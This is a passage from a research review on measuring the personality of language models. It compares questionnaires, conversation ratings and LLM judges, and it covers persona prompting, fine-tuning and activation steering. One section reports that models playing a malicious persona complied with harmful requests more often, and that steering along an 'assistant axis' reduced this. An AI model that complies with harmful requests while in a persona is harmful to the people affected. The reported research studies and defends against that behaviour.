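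Wang and colleagues attribute the questionnaire's better accuracy on the Big Five to the overlap between its items and the character descriptions in the prompt. When asked to tell a story about an ambiguous picture, the model instead has to express the character's cheerfulness through the story it writes.

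## Personality rated from conversations

An observer can learn little about a model's personality from a single reply. In a conversation, the model's partner can disagree, ask for a favour or change the subject, and the observer can see how the model reacts. But a trait will only show if the partner and the topic give the model a chance to express it.

To get a trait score from a conversation, a researcher must choose who talks with the model, who rates it, and what the rater reads. A user who has just talked with a chatbot rates a conversation that they helped to steer. An outside reader or an LLM judge reads a transcript, sometimes with a description of the situation. Raters either fill in a personality questionnaire about the model or give it a score from 1 to 5 for each trait. The researcher then averages over the items, and over raters or conversations if there are several. A questionnaire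 takes longer, but the researcher can directly compare the rater's answers with the model's own answers to the same statements.

### What users noticed in 500 chatbots

In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with distinct personality designs and tested whether the chatbots' questionnaire scores matched the impressions of people who talked with them. In the 2025 COLM conference version, the scores correlated only weakly with both the traits people perceived and the quality of the interaction.

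This result counts against questionnaires more than a weak correlation among default assistants would, because these chatbots were designed to differ. Either the designs changed how the chatbots described themselves more than how they talked, or users had trouble seeing the differences.

Noise in the users' ratings could explain part of the result. People disagree about how much talking makes someone talkative, and one conversation is a small sample. If a single user's rating had a reliability of .40 and the questionnaire .95, a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .31.

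The weak correlation with interaction quality is easier to accept, because quality is an outcome rather than a second measure of the trait, and a trait need not improve a chatbot's performance on every task. Talkativeness may make a chatbot more pleasant in casual conversation but tiresome when it gives instructions, and these effects would cancel out over a mixture of tasks. Zou and colleagues found that the task affected how a chatbot's personality came across, and they recommend evaluating chatbots in interaction and in context.

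### Fifteen acquaintances for every character

Huang and Hadfi, whose disagreeable character Ethan opened this report, replaced the users with other characters played by GPT-4o. Each of the 100 characters under study had a random name, an age between 15 and 80, and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt described each level with three adjectives, so a character at level 2 for extraversion might be "timid", "silent" and "unsociable".

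The 15 acquaintances who rated each character were five friends, five relatives and five people from work. A separate model invented the exact relationship and five everyday scenarios for each pair. It was told to write concrete situations that would show the character's personality, without presuming what that personality was. The acquaintance opened each conversation, which ended when both sides indicated that it was over. The acquaintance then rated the character on 50 statements, with its own five conversations in the prompt. The observer score is the average of the 15 ratings, so it draws on 75 conversations.

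The first two rows below give rank correlations over these characters. For the other two rows, people read five conversations each and filled in the same questionnaire about the character.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-report | .97 | .95 | .95 | .94 | .93 |
| Assigned level and observers | .55 | .85 | .84 | .84 | .86 |
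| Human readers and self-report | −.25 | .47 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
| Human readers and observers | .48 | .43 | .76 | .85 | .42 |

Huang and Hadfi conclude that self-reports mostly repeat the adjectives in the prompt, while observers respond to what the character does. The first row supports their claim about self-reports. But the second row shows that the adjectives also affected the conversations, because observers who never saw the adjectives still put the characters in nearly the right order on four of the five traits. On those traits, agreement between self-reports and observer ratings was between .85 and .90, far higher than the .32 to .47 found between people's self-reports and their acquaintances' ratings.

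The study's design may explain why its correlations were higher than the weak ones Zou and colleagues found. Its characters ran from one extreme to the other, a model had designed the scenarios to bring out personality, and each score combined 15 ratings. These advantages are absent when a user asks a chatbot for help. The high figures show that questionnaires and conversations can give similar rankings of strongly drawn personas when observers see a lot of revealing material.

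The evidence from human readers is much thinner, because Huang and Hadfi collected only 16 usable ratings. The 95 percent interval around the .48 for openness therefore runs from about zero to .8, and the intervals for self-report and observers overlap on every trait. The same comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 gave similar results, and across the three models the observers agreed with the human readers better than self-report did in 12 of 15 cases. However, the three comparisons presumably share the same 16 ratings, since there were no others, so this count is weaker evidence than it appears.

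Human readers and observers also shared the advantage of having read conversations without seeing the adjectives. Their agreement is good evidence about how the conversations come across. Human partners would be needed to show that the character would make the same impression on someone who could steer the conversation differently.

### Why Ethan seemed nicer than he said he was

Ethan's observers gave him 2.6 for conscientiousness, exactly his own rating, and 1.6 for extraversion against his 1.5, so they weren't poor judges in general. They were further off on openness (1.8 against 1.0) and furthest off on agreeableness, where the gap was 1.3 points.

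In the conversation that Huang and Hadfi print, Ethan's mentor Jacob asks him how to divide a project's resources. Ethan advises sticking to what they already do, says that trying something new is rarely worth the risk, and apologises for not being more help. His answers show a dislike of novelty, as his prompt required, but almost nothing disagreeable. Jacob, who has no personality prompt and talks like a polite assistant, tells Ethan that his perspective is valuable and thanks him. Ethan might have behaved differently if Jacob had rejected his advice or criticised his work. Conversation partners affect people in this way too. *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* (2025), on inferring users' traits from chat, found that agents with different personalities drew out different sides of the users.

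The gap extended beyond Ethan. Across the 100 characters, observers on average rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the characters rated themselves, and conscientiousness 0.39 points higher. For the other three traits, the average difference was at most 0.2 points. The pattern was similar when Huang and Hadfi reworded the instructions, reversed the rating scale or presented all 50 statements at once. The agreeableness gap also appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

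Huang and Hadfi speculate that post-training has biased the self-reports. This seems mistaken, because default assistants describe themselves as very agreeable, so a bias from this training should raise self-ratings, and here they were lower than the observers' ratings. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its prompt when rating itself but then talked more politely than the prompt specified. The human readers' agreeableness ratings support this explanation, since they differed from the observers' by 0.47 points on average and from the self-reports by 1.19.

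### What averaging over observers removes

Suppose observer n gives a character the rating

xₙ = t + b + eₙ,

where t is the rating that the character's behaviour deserves, b an error that all the observers share, and eₙ an error peculiar to this observer. If the individual errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.6, averaging 15 observers reduces their effect to 0.6 / √15, or about 0.15. The shared error b remains in full, however many observers there are.

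This experiment has several likely sources of shared error. All 15 observers are GPT-4o, so if that model rates leniently, they all do. They are also all polite and give a disagreeable character little provocation. An error of the same size for every character only shifts the scores, but one that differs between characters also weakens the correlations. This may have happened with openness, where the correlation with the assigned level stayed near .60 and extra observers hardly helped. If conversations about lawns and project budgets give a character no occasion to be imaginative, adding observers won't reveal its imagination. Different scenarios would help more than additional GPT-4o observers. So would human observers or models from other developers, provided they don't share the same bias, though Contreras's LLM judges came from three developers and still leaned towards the models' self-descriptions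 on one trait.

For the other traits, agreement stopped improving at about five to seven observers. Averaging is enough to explain this, because the first few observers add most of the reliability, whoever they are. If two single observers correlate .60, the formula given earlier for averaging occasions puts the reliability of the average at .88 for five observers, .91 for seven and .96 for fifteen. An early version of the study relates the number to the five or so people in a typical person's innermost social circle.

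Averaging ratings across observers can also hide real differences in behavior. Observers from work rated the characters slightly higher on conscientiousness than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated them higher on agreeableness than observers from work did. If the characters behaved differently at work and at home, those differences are part of the personality they show in conversation.

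### Interviews and judges of character

Whether a trait appears in free conversation depends partly on chance. An interviewer can instead ask every agent the same open questions, and a rater can score the answers. InCharacter (2024) used psychological interviews in this way to test agents that play fictional characters. A structured interview falls between a questionnaire and an observed conversation, because the answers contain more than a number from 1 to 5, but an agent answering questions about its own habits is still describing itself.

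Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that questionnaires and static interviews miss how a character behaves as a dialogue develops. They focus on persona fidelity, which is how well an agent's behaviour fits the psychology and style of its assigned persona. An agent can get every fact about its character right and still not sound like that character. The usual method is to ask an LLM judge for one overall score, but they argue that such judges give too much credit to fluent, helpful replies that are out of character.

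Their own method, PRISM, divides the judgement into three: how the reply frames the task, what stance it takes towards the other person, and its style of language. For each, the judge chooses between a description that fits the persona, an unclear one and an opposite one. If the persona is highly agreeable, the options for stance are roughly warm and accommodating, flat or generic, and blunt. PRISM shuffles the order of the options, reads the probability that the judge assigns to each, and averages the three probabilities of a fit:

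fidelity = (fit in task + fit in stance + fit in style) / 3.

A reply with probabilities of .50, .70 and .30 would score .50, and the separate values would show that its style was the weakest part.

To test judges, Li and colleagues took replies written for a known trait and created mismatched pairs of personas and replies. In the easy test, they replaced the persona's trait with its opposite, so a reply written to be highly agreeable was paired with a persona low in agreeableness. In the hard test, they paired the persona with a reply written for a different trait, or the reply with a persona defined by a different trait. The "all correct" columns below give the percentage of groups in which the true match beat every mismatch. The last column gives the percentage of single comparisons that the true match won.

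| Judge and method | Easy, all correct | Hard, all correct | Hard, single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, one overall mark | 77.8 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4, one overall mark | 97.0 | 44.6 | 78.9 |

The "all correct" columns exaggerate PRISM's advantage because a judge that gives whole-number scores often gives the same score twice, and a tie counts as a failure. A Llama 3.1 judge that gave one overall score got 3.9 percent of the hard groups right, while random guessing without ties would get about 33 percent. Single comparisons are fairer because they normally count a tie as half a success. On these, PRISM improved Qwen2.5 by about nine points and brought it slightly above GPT-5.4. The three-part method therefore seems to help, but by less than the jump from 36.5 to 68.2 suggests.

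The drop from the easy test to the hard one matters for anyone who uses LLM judges to rate traits. GPT-5.4 almost always distinguished an agreeable reply from a disagreeable one, but was far less able to distinguish agreeableness from other traits, such as extraversion. This is weak discriminant validity, as discussed in the first section. The test's design may partly explain the result. Someone can be both outgoing and kind, so a reply written to sound extraverted may also suit an agreeable persona, although the benchmark counts the pair as a mismatch. Li and colleagues had people check their test cases, but the traits themselves overlap.

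PRISM also needs a specified persona against which to measure how well a reply fits, and a default assistant has none unless its developer writes one.

### A salesperson, a customer and a friend

A persona prompt is rarely the only instruction a model has. A shop's chatbot is also told that it is a salesperson, and perhaps that it should be enthusiastic. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied these instructions separately in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2 one of six personality settings (high on one of the Big Five traits, or no personality prompt), one of three roles (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer) and one of three styles (as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or unspecified). For each of the 54 combinations, they generated 20 ten-turn conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, then had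 Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the personality GPT-5.2 expressed.

The table gives the share of the variation in English ratings that each instruction explained by itself. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share left after also accounting for all the instructions' combined effects. This is the variation between conversations with identical prompts.

| Rated trait | Personality prompt | Role | Style | Identical prompts |
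|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .31 | .25 | .04 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .07 | .09 | .41 | .24 |
| Extraversion | .21 | .19 | .27 | .24 |
| Agreeableness | .12 | .07 | .40 | .32 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | .08 | .05 | .07 |

The personality prompt largely determined how neurotic the model seemed but had little effect on how conscientious it seemed, which depended more on whether the model had been told to be rational. Even without a personality prompt, an emotional style made GPT-5.2 seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable, and a rational style made it seem more conscientious and less extraverted.

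The role a model played affected how strongly its assigned personality showed. When GPT-5.2 played a salesperson, its personality profiles were much alike whatever trait the prompt had assigned, except neuroticism. The effect of one instruction also depended on the others. An emotional style made a conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious, but had no such effect on a conscientious salesperson or customer.

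These shares depend on how forcefully each prompt was written. The neurotic persona was "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying", and as a chat partner it received the maximum score in every style, so its prompt was bound to explain a large share. The agreeable persona's prompt may have had less effect, since an assistant that is kind by default has little room to become kinder. Nagao and colleagues assigned only high levels of each trait. The personality prompt might well have explained more if they had included a disagreeable persona.

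No people rated these conversations, but Nagao and colleagues checked the ratings by having a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the English ones. The two judges' ratings correlated at .90 for neuroticism, between .76 and .82 for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and .50 for agreeableness. Their average agreeableness scores were close, which suggests that the correlation was low because most conversations were similarly agreeable.

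The difference between languages was small by the same standard. English and Japanese scores for the same combination typically differed by 0.30 to 0.50 points, while the two judges differed by 0.28 to 0.57 on the same English text. Neuroticism was the clearest exception, with a difference of 0.50 between languages and 0.28 between judges. Emotional chat seemed more neurotic in English, and a neurotic but rational salesperson seemed calmer in Japanese. The judge's instructions were in English both times, so part of the difference may come from how well the judge reads each language.

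### One persona in four situations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) tested the same personality prompts in four situations. An agent prompted to show a high or low level of one trait talked with a partner agent that had no personality prompt. In the first task, the prompted agent answered three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time. In the second, it was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In the third, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to save them from a fire. In the fourth, the partner described a personal trouble, such as failing an exam again, and the prompted agent had to comfort the partner.

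Three ways of scoring the conversations gave different results on how much the situation matters. Word counts hardly changed between tasks. Agents high in agreeableness used positive-emotion words at a rate of 10.3 or 10.4 in every task, including the refund dispute, and agents low in agreeableness at 4.6 or 4.7. A classifier trained to recognise personality from text separated high from low most clearly in the casual questions, and less clearly in the dispute and the artworks task. Ratings by an LLM judge that was told the situation showed the clearest differences in the casual questions and the artworks task. The evidence that personality expression varies with context therefore comes from the classifier and the judge, whose results conflict on the artworks task.

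For the two tasks with a decision, Han, Kwon and Gratch also measured what the agents did. Buyers high in agreeableness had given up over 40 percent of their refund by the end, while buyers low in agreeableness mostly stayed below 10 percent. In the artworks task, the researchers added up how many places each item had moved from the agent's first ranking. Adopting the partner's opposite ranking would give a total of 12. Agents high in agreeableness or openness reached 6 or 7, about halfway, and those low in these traits stayed below 3. These tasks seem to give an agreeable persona a natural way to act agreeably, unlike the card games and moral dilemmas of the behavioural experiments.

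Neurotic buyers barely conceded anything and reached no agreements, but in the artworks task neurotic agents agreed with their partner 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for calm agents. All the published rates are multiples of ten, which suggests ten conversations per condition. If so, a gap between 90 and 30 percent would be unlikely by chance (p is about .02), though it is one comparison among ten, and the other differences in agreement could easily be due to chance.

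### Inconsistency, or a trait in different situations

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that stands firm in a dispute but gives way over a ranking is inconsistent. In their review, Zierahn and colleagues count it against language models that scores change with the prompt and the partner. Han, Kwon and Gratch take the opposite view, drawing on Fleeson and Jayawickreme's Whole Trait Theory, which defines a human personality trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. An extravert is quiet at some hours and talkative at others, but their states are more extraverted overall than an introvert's. These shifts have causes, such as the person's goals, beliefs and feelings at the time. On this view, variation between situations is part of having a trait, and it counts against a trait only if the average is also unstable or the variation has no pattern.

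Both sides can accept that the variation isn't mainly random. In Nagao and colleagues' data, differences between conversations with identical prompts account for 7 to 32 percent of the variation, so most of it follows from something in the instructions. But a model that was only obeying its instructions would produce the same result. If a model is told to be "as rational as possible" and is then rated as conscientious, it has followed an instruction about its manner, and its own dispositions need not have responded to a situation.

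Separating the explanations takes a design in which the same agents meet many situations, several times each. A rating then has four parts:

rating = agent + situation + agent's own pattern in that situation + remainder.

An agent's personality ratings can be split into three parts. The first is how the agent differs from others on average, and the second is how a situation affects every agent, as when salespeople all sound organised. The third would cover how a particular agent responds to particular situations, such as a neurotic agent that resists in conflict and yields in cooperation. Whole Trait Theory requires the average differences between agents to be substantial. To test this, a researcher could average each agent's ratings over half of the situations and correlate those averages with the ones from the other half, much as Fleeson's studies compared people's averages for separate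 weeks.

The third part has to hold in new scenarios. If neurotic agents also resist in a quarrel about rent and give way when planning a trip, they have a pattern. If the result reverses when someone rewords the refund dispute without changing what is at stake, the wording produced it. Tosato and colleagues found this kind of instability in questionnaires. But the standard should not be higher than people can meet, and people's patterns in particular situations are much less stable than their general dispositions.

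Personas make the test of averages too easy, because the personality adjectives stay in the prompt in every situation. Default assistants are better subjects, but the study would need many of them because they differ so little from each other. A researcher could test the proposed mechanism by keeping the role and wording fixed and changing only the goal, for example by telling one buyer that the refund is all that matters and another that they will need this seller again. The study would also need to put people through the same situations to show whether the models shift in the same directions as people. Han, Kwon and Gratch leave a comparison with human conversations to future work, and they leave open whether the shifts they observed serve the same function as in people.

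## What prompting, training and steering change

When a questionnaire score and a rating from conversation correlate, something other than the trait may have produced both. Researchers can learn more by deliberately changing the trait and checking which measures change with it. Suppose a developer trains a model to be more agreeable, and its self-rating rises. If observers unaware of the training also find its conversation kinder, the training has changed something that affects both measures. If only the self-rating rises, the developer has mainly changed how the model describes itself.

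This reasoning fails when the intervention resembles the test. A model trained on thousands of questionnaire answers will do well on another questionnaire. Conversation has the same problem, because a classifier built from a model's training conversations will recognise the style the model learned from them. The most informative result is a change in a measure that the intervention did not target.

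Prompting a model to adopt a personality has mostly changed its self-reports without a matching change in its behaviour on laboratory tasks. Serapio-García and colleagues reliably shifted questionnaire scores by putting trait adjectives in the prompt, but the personas used by Han and colleagues and by Kocielnik and colleagues affected self-reports much more than behaviour.

### Three ways to change a trait

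*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, divides the methods into prompting, training, and changes made inside the model while it generates text.

Prompting is the simplest of the three methods. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tried a prompt that gives a score out of 100 and a short description for each trait, so a conscientiousness score of 20 comes with the words "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured".

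Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) start from about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a humorous one that is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. A teacher model answers users' requests with these statements in its prompt, and the model in training answers the same requests without them. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the teacher's answers more probable relative to its own.

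Steering changes neither the prompt nor the trained model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, took pairs of answers to the same questions, one expressing a high level of a trait and the other a low level. They recorded the activations for both sets and calculated

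direction = average activations for the high answers − average activations for the low answers.

If each token's activations were only two numbers, and they averaged (5, 2) for the high answers and (1, 2) for the low answers, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer. A larger multiple should make the trait stronger, and a negative one should make it weaker.

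The direction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote Handa and colleagues' low answers, while the high ones came from an earlier dataset, so the direction may partly reflect a difference between the two sources. The direction for openness also overlapped with conscientiousness. Handa and colleagues tried to separate them by mixing in a second direction, from conscientious answers to open ones, but steering still raised the openness score by only .10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

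### What the change costs

Handa and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and prompting and fine-tuning on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. A classifier scored individual answers for the target trait. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for an assistant. The table shows the published changes averaged over the five traits, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

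| Model and method | Target trait | MMLU accuracy | GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, prompting | +.69 | −.07 | +.08 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuning | +.74 | −.07 | −.06 |
| Gemma 2, steering | +.39 | −.26 | −.07 |
| Llama 3, prompting | +.65 | −.02 | −.02 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | +.75 | −.01 | +.02 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning expresses traits most strongly but worsens task performance, but their figures only partly support this. On Gemma 2, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting only for agreeableness (.97 against .50) and slightly lower on the other four traits. The average drop in MMLU score was the same for both methods. GAIA had only 53 questions, so a drop of .06 is about three questions.

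Steering did the most damage. Steering for agreeableness lowered MMLU accuracy by .45. Guessing among four options gives .25, so a model that started below .70 ended up doing worse than chance. It is hard to say that such a model has changed only in agreeableness.

No method raised openness by more than .24. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests this is because models already score near the maximum for openness.

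This comparison measured personality only in single answers, so it leaves open whether the changes would carry over to a questionnaire. The classifier also comes from the same earlier project as the examples that Handa and colleagues used for prompting and fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a style the classifier could already detect.

### Steadier answers, but not the intended profile

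Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on ordinary writing and tested them with a questionnaire, which avoids the most obvious overlap between training and test. They used 2,467 personal essays, each with labels classing its writer as high or low on each Big Five trait. After training, each model wrote an essay and then answered items from the IPIP-NEO.

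They first checked whether training made the answers less variable under three different wordings of the test. In the four models they report, the variance of the answers fell from 1.5–1.9 to 1.2–1.5, which they interpret as better reliability. However, they describe this as variance across 32 assigned profiles, one for every combination of high and low traits, and answers should differ between a profile high in neuroticism and one low in it. A model that rated every statement 3 would have no variance and express no profile. The drop could therefore mean that the models answered more consistently or that they distinguished less between the profiles.

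The accuracy results make the second reading plausible. Rajput and colleagues counted a profile as correct only if the questionnaire result matched the target, positive or negative, on all five traits. The best result in their main comparison was 3 correct profiles out of 32, from Gemma 7B before any training. Random guessing would get one right on average, and three or more about 8 percent of the time. The models did this poorly even though the test prompt included the target profile, with instructions to answer as if they were "positive in openness" and so on.

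Getting all five traits in a profile right is a demanding standard, since a method that gets each one right 70 percent of the time, independently, gets all five right only 17 percent of the time (.70⁵). Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated its success by counting traits one at a time. They have a point, because users encounter all the traits together. But under their measure, a method that always got four traits right and always missed the fifth would also fail.

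To test whether exposure to the questionnaire would help, they also added half of its items, with suitable answers, to the training prompts. With these additions, no trained model in the main comparison got more than two profiles right. The expected advantage did not appear, perhaps because the models had learned to write an essay after reading the items, not to answer them. Nobody rated the essays for personality, so the training may have changed the models' writing in ways the questionnaire missed.

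### Moving the conversation or the questionnaire

Cho and colleagues measured both views. Their method, FATE-5, takes a target between 0 and 100 for each trait. A small network converts the five targets into 64 lists of numbers, which the language model processes before the conversation as if they were words. The researchers train the network on about 46,000 personality-labelled conversations and Reddit comments, and on questionnaire answers calculated from the targets. For example, a target of 75 for agreeableness gives a 4 on ordinary items and a 2 on reversed ones. A second stage of training makes the replies sound more natural.

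The test of expressed personality had two agents with different random profiles talk for ten turns, and judges then decided which agent showed more of a given trait. Random guessing would be right half the time. Even a perfect method would make mistakes, because the two random targets are within 10 points of each other in about one conversation in five. The questionnaires were the BFI-2 and a ten-item test, neither of which was in FATE-5's training data.

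The table gives the results for Llama 3. Cho and colleagues rebuilt two earlier methods, PsychAdapter and DPG, and trained them on the same conversations, but without the questionnaire answers. The questionnaire correlation shows whether a trait's score rises as its target rises. The error is the typical distance between target and score, and a method that always answered 50 would have an error of 28.9.

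| Method | Right agent, LLM judges (%) | Right agent, people (%) | Naturalness, people (0–100) | Questionnaire correlation | Questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 63.7 | 73.3 | 74.4 | .93 | 20.7 |
| Steering | 77.3 | 78.5 | 20.2 | .45 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 71.2 | 53.6 | .67 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 69.9 | 66.2 | .74 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 | .99 | 10.5 |

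Steering made the agents' traits easy to recognise in conversation, but their questionnaire scores were no closer to the targets than a constant answer of 50. The scores did tend to move in the right direction, particularly in the two models other than OLMo 2, where they correlated with the targets at .74 and .78. Prompting had the opposite weakness. In OLMo 2, prompted agents' questionnaire scores correlated with the targets at .94 when the model had to reply with a single digit and at .65 in a more conversational format, but judges picked the right agent in conversation only 51.3 percent of the time. A developer who checked this model with a strict questionnaire would think the prompt worked very well, even though users would notice almost no effect.

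People judged only ten conversations per method, so the small differences between their ratings mean little. The gap in naturalness is too large to dismiss, but may depend on how researchers apply the steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, steering a few selected attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) raised trait scores without making the text less coherent.

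FATE-5's correlation of .99 illustrates the trap described above. FATE-5 is the only method in the table that trained on questionnaire answers, and its training set included the BFI, the predecessor of the BFI-2. The formula also gives every item for a trait the answer that the target implies, without the inconsistency found in people. The correlation is good evidence that a model can learn to report five numbers through new items, but weak evidence that questionnaires measure its character.

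Leaving the questionnaire answers out of training reduced the judges' accuracy for FATE-5 from 75.3 percent to 51.3 percent, which is about chance. Learning to fill in questionnaires had therefore improved how the agents expressed traits in conversation. This kind of carry-over between views would suggest a shared trait. But PsychAdapter reached 77.0 percent without any questionnaire answers, so they aren't generally necessary. They may have helped FATE-5 because a calculated answer follows exactly from the target, whereas a single Reddit comment is weak evidence of its writer's scores. The network may have needed the cleaner signal to learn what the five numbers meant.

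### Changing the assistant's own character

Most characters in these experiments are personas assigned for a test. Maiya and colleagues instead tried to change the default assistant, and chose not to use questionnaires. They trained three small open models into 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one.

To measure behavior, the researchers gave a model two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's request, and an LLM judge guessed which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated a chess-style rating for each trait. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of .44 before training and .87 after training for the loving character. Traits that the training statements never mentioned also fell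 in the rankings when they conflicted with the new character.

This measure is still partly self-description, since one version of the instruction asks for the trait that "feels most like you". But the model expresses its choice through how it answers and never has to rate itself.

Maiya and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and on 2,000 conversations it had held with a copy of itself. To test the effect, they had the original model answer a request in its usual manner, then had the trained model continue when the user asked for more. They used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. Adding the reflections and conversations to the training raised the classifier's F1 score from .79 to .95 for Llama, from .66 to .86 for Qwen and from .84 to .95 for Gemma.

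Training on self-description can make a model's later answers more consistent with its character. The self-description itself may not have been responsible, because the extra stage also gave the models 12,000 more texts written in character, and the experiment had no comparison group trained on the same amount of in-character text about other subjects.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the default assistant's internal activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their software needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It generates contrasting answers and takes the difference between their average activations, as Handa and colleagues did. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that these directions can both steer traits such as sycophancy and detect when fine-tuning has shifted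 them. A developer could then notice a change in character without asking the model about it, but the measurement would still need to be validated against the model's behavior.

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in models' activations that separates the default assistant from other characters. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a lawyer, a ghost and a jester. The "assistant axis" is the difference between the average activations for the default assistant and for the characters.

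Steering along this axis changed what the models said about themselves and what they did. Qwen, prompted to act as a debugger, normally gave its own name when asked. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests from users who had told them to play a malicious character. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models and had them complete "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant produced more words like "friendly" and "kind", so the axis also affects self-descriptions that resemble agreeableness.

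They then developed a gentler intervention that acts only when a model drifts too far. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed, the activations h become

h − v × min(position of h on the axis − τ, 0).

With a limit of 5 and a position of 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged. This method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering their benchmark scores. The researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

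Position on the axis also predicted behaviour without steering. In an experiment with Qwen, the further the model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn. Lu and colleagues reported correlations between .39 and .52. But personas at the same distance could behave very differently. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

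Models' positions on the axis also changed during conversations. They stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code, but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about consciousness. The latest user message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in position. Scores from a questionnaire given in an empty context may therefore describe the model at the assistant end of the axis, while a user in a long, emotional conversation is talking to it at a different position.

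### What a shared internal direction would establish

Lu and colleagues cite work that comes close to finding a direction that predicts both how agreeable a model says it is and how agreeably it behaves. In one study, models that had learned a behaviour through fine-tuning could describe it without seeing examples. In another, a single steering vector was enough to reproduce this effect.

The strongest version of the experiment would calculate the steering direction from answers to ordinary requests, then steer the model and give it a questionnaire in a separate session to rule out priming. If its self-ratings changed in step with its conduct, both would share a cause inside the model. The experiment would also need to include a random direction of the same length for comparison and keep the steering modest, because a model that has lost the ability to answer exam questions may well give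 unusual self-ratings too.

However, the shared cause might be how closely the model follows its training as an assistant, rather than agreeableness. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of characters, the main dimension ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter", which combines at least three of the Big Five. Steering along a direction like this could change every desirable self-rating and behaviour at once. To show that the direction represents agreeableness, researchers would have to find that steering along it changes agreeable answers and conduct without changing, for example, conscientiousness.

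Self-ratings and conduct could also agree poorly in normal use even if steering moves both. If the position along a direction correlates .50 with each, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate only .50 × .50, or .25, with each other. The direction alone also wouldn't allow a comparison between assistants, because each model has its own activations. A position of 5 in Llama has no fixed equivalent in Qwen, so someone choosing between the two would still have to compare what they do.

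## What stored memories say about a user's personality

The report so far has covered the personalities of models. Assistants also keep notes about their users, and a researcher could try to infer a user's personality from these notes.

### From a remark to a note

The first section's note about Anna's worry over deadlines might begin when she asks an assistant to shorten a report and adds that the deadline is making her nervous. The model picks out anything worth keeping from her message and paraphrases it in a note. The software may retrieve the note weeks later, when she asks for help with another project.

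Information about Anna can get lost or change at each step. She mentions only what comes up in her requests. The model saves details that seem useful for later, which may not be the ones most typical of her. When it rewrites what she said, it can also record a feeling about one report as a habit.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed since its launch in April 2024. At first the model saved individual notes during a conversation, which OpenAI calls saved memories. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and updates ChatGPT's memory. It began releasing a more capable version in 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this version replaces the list of notes with a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

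OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to help, rather than searching every source for every answer. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT may consider a user's earlier remark that they like Thai food when they ask what to have for lunch. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and some can switch back to the older list.

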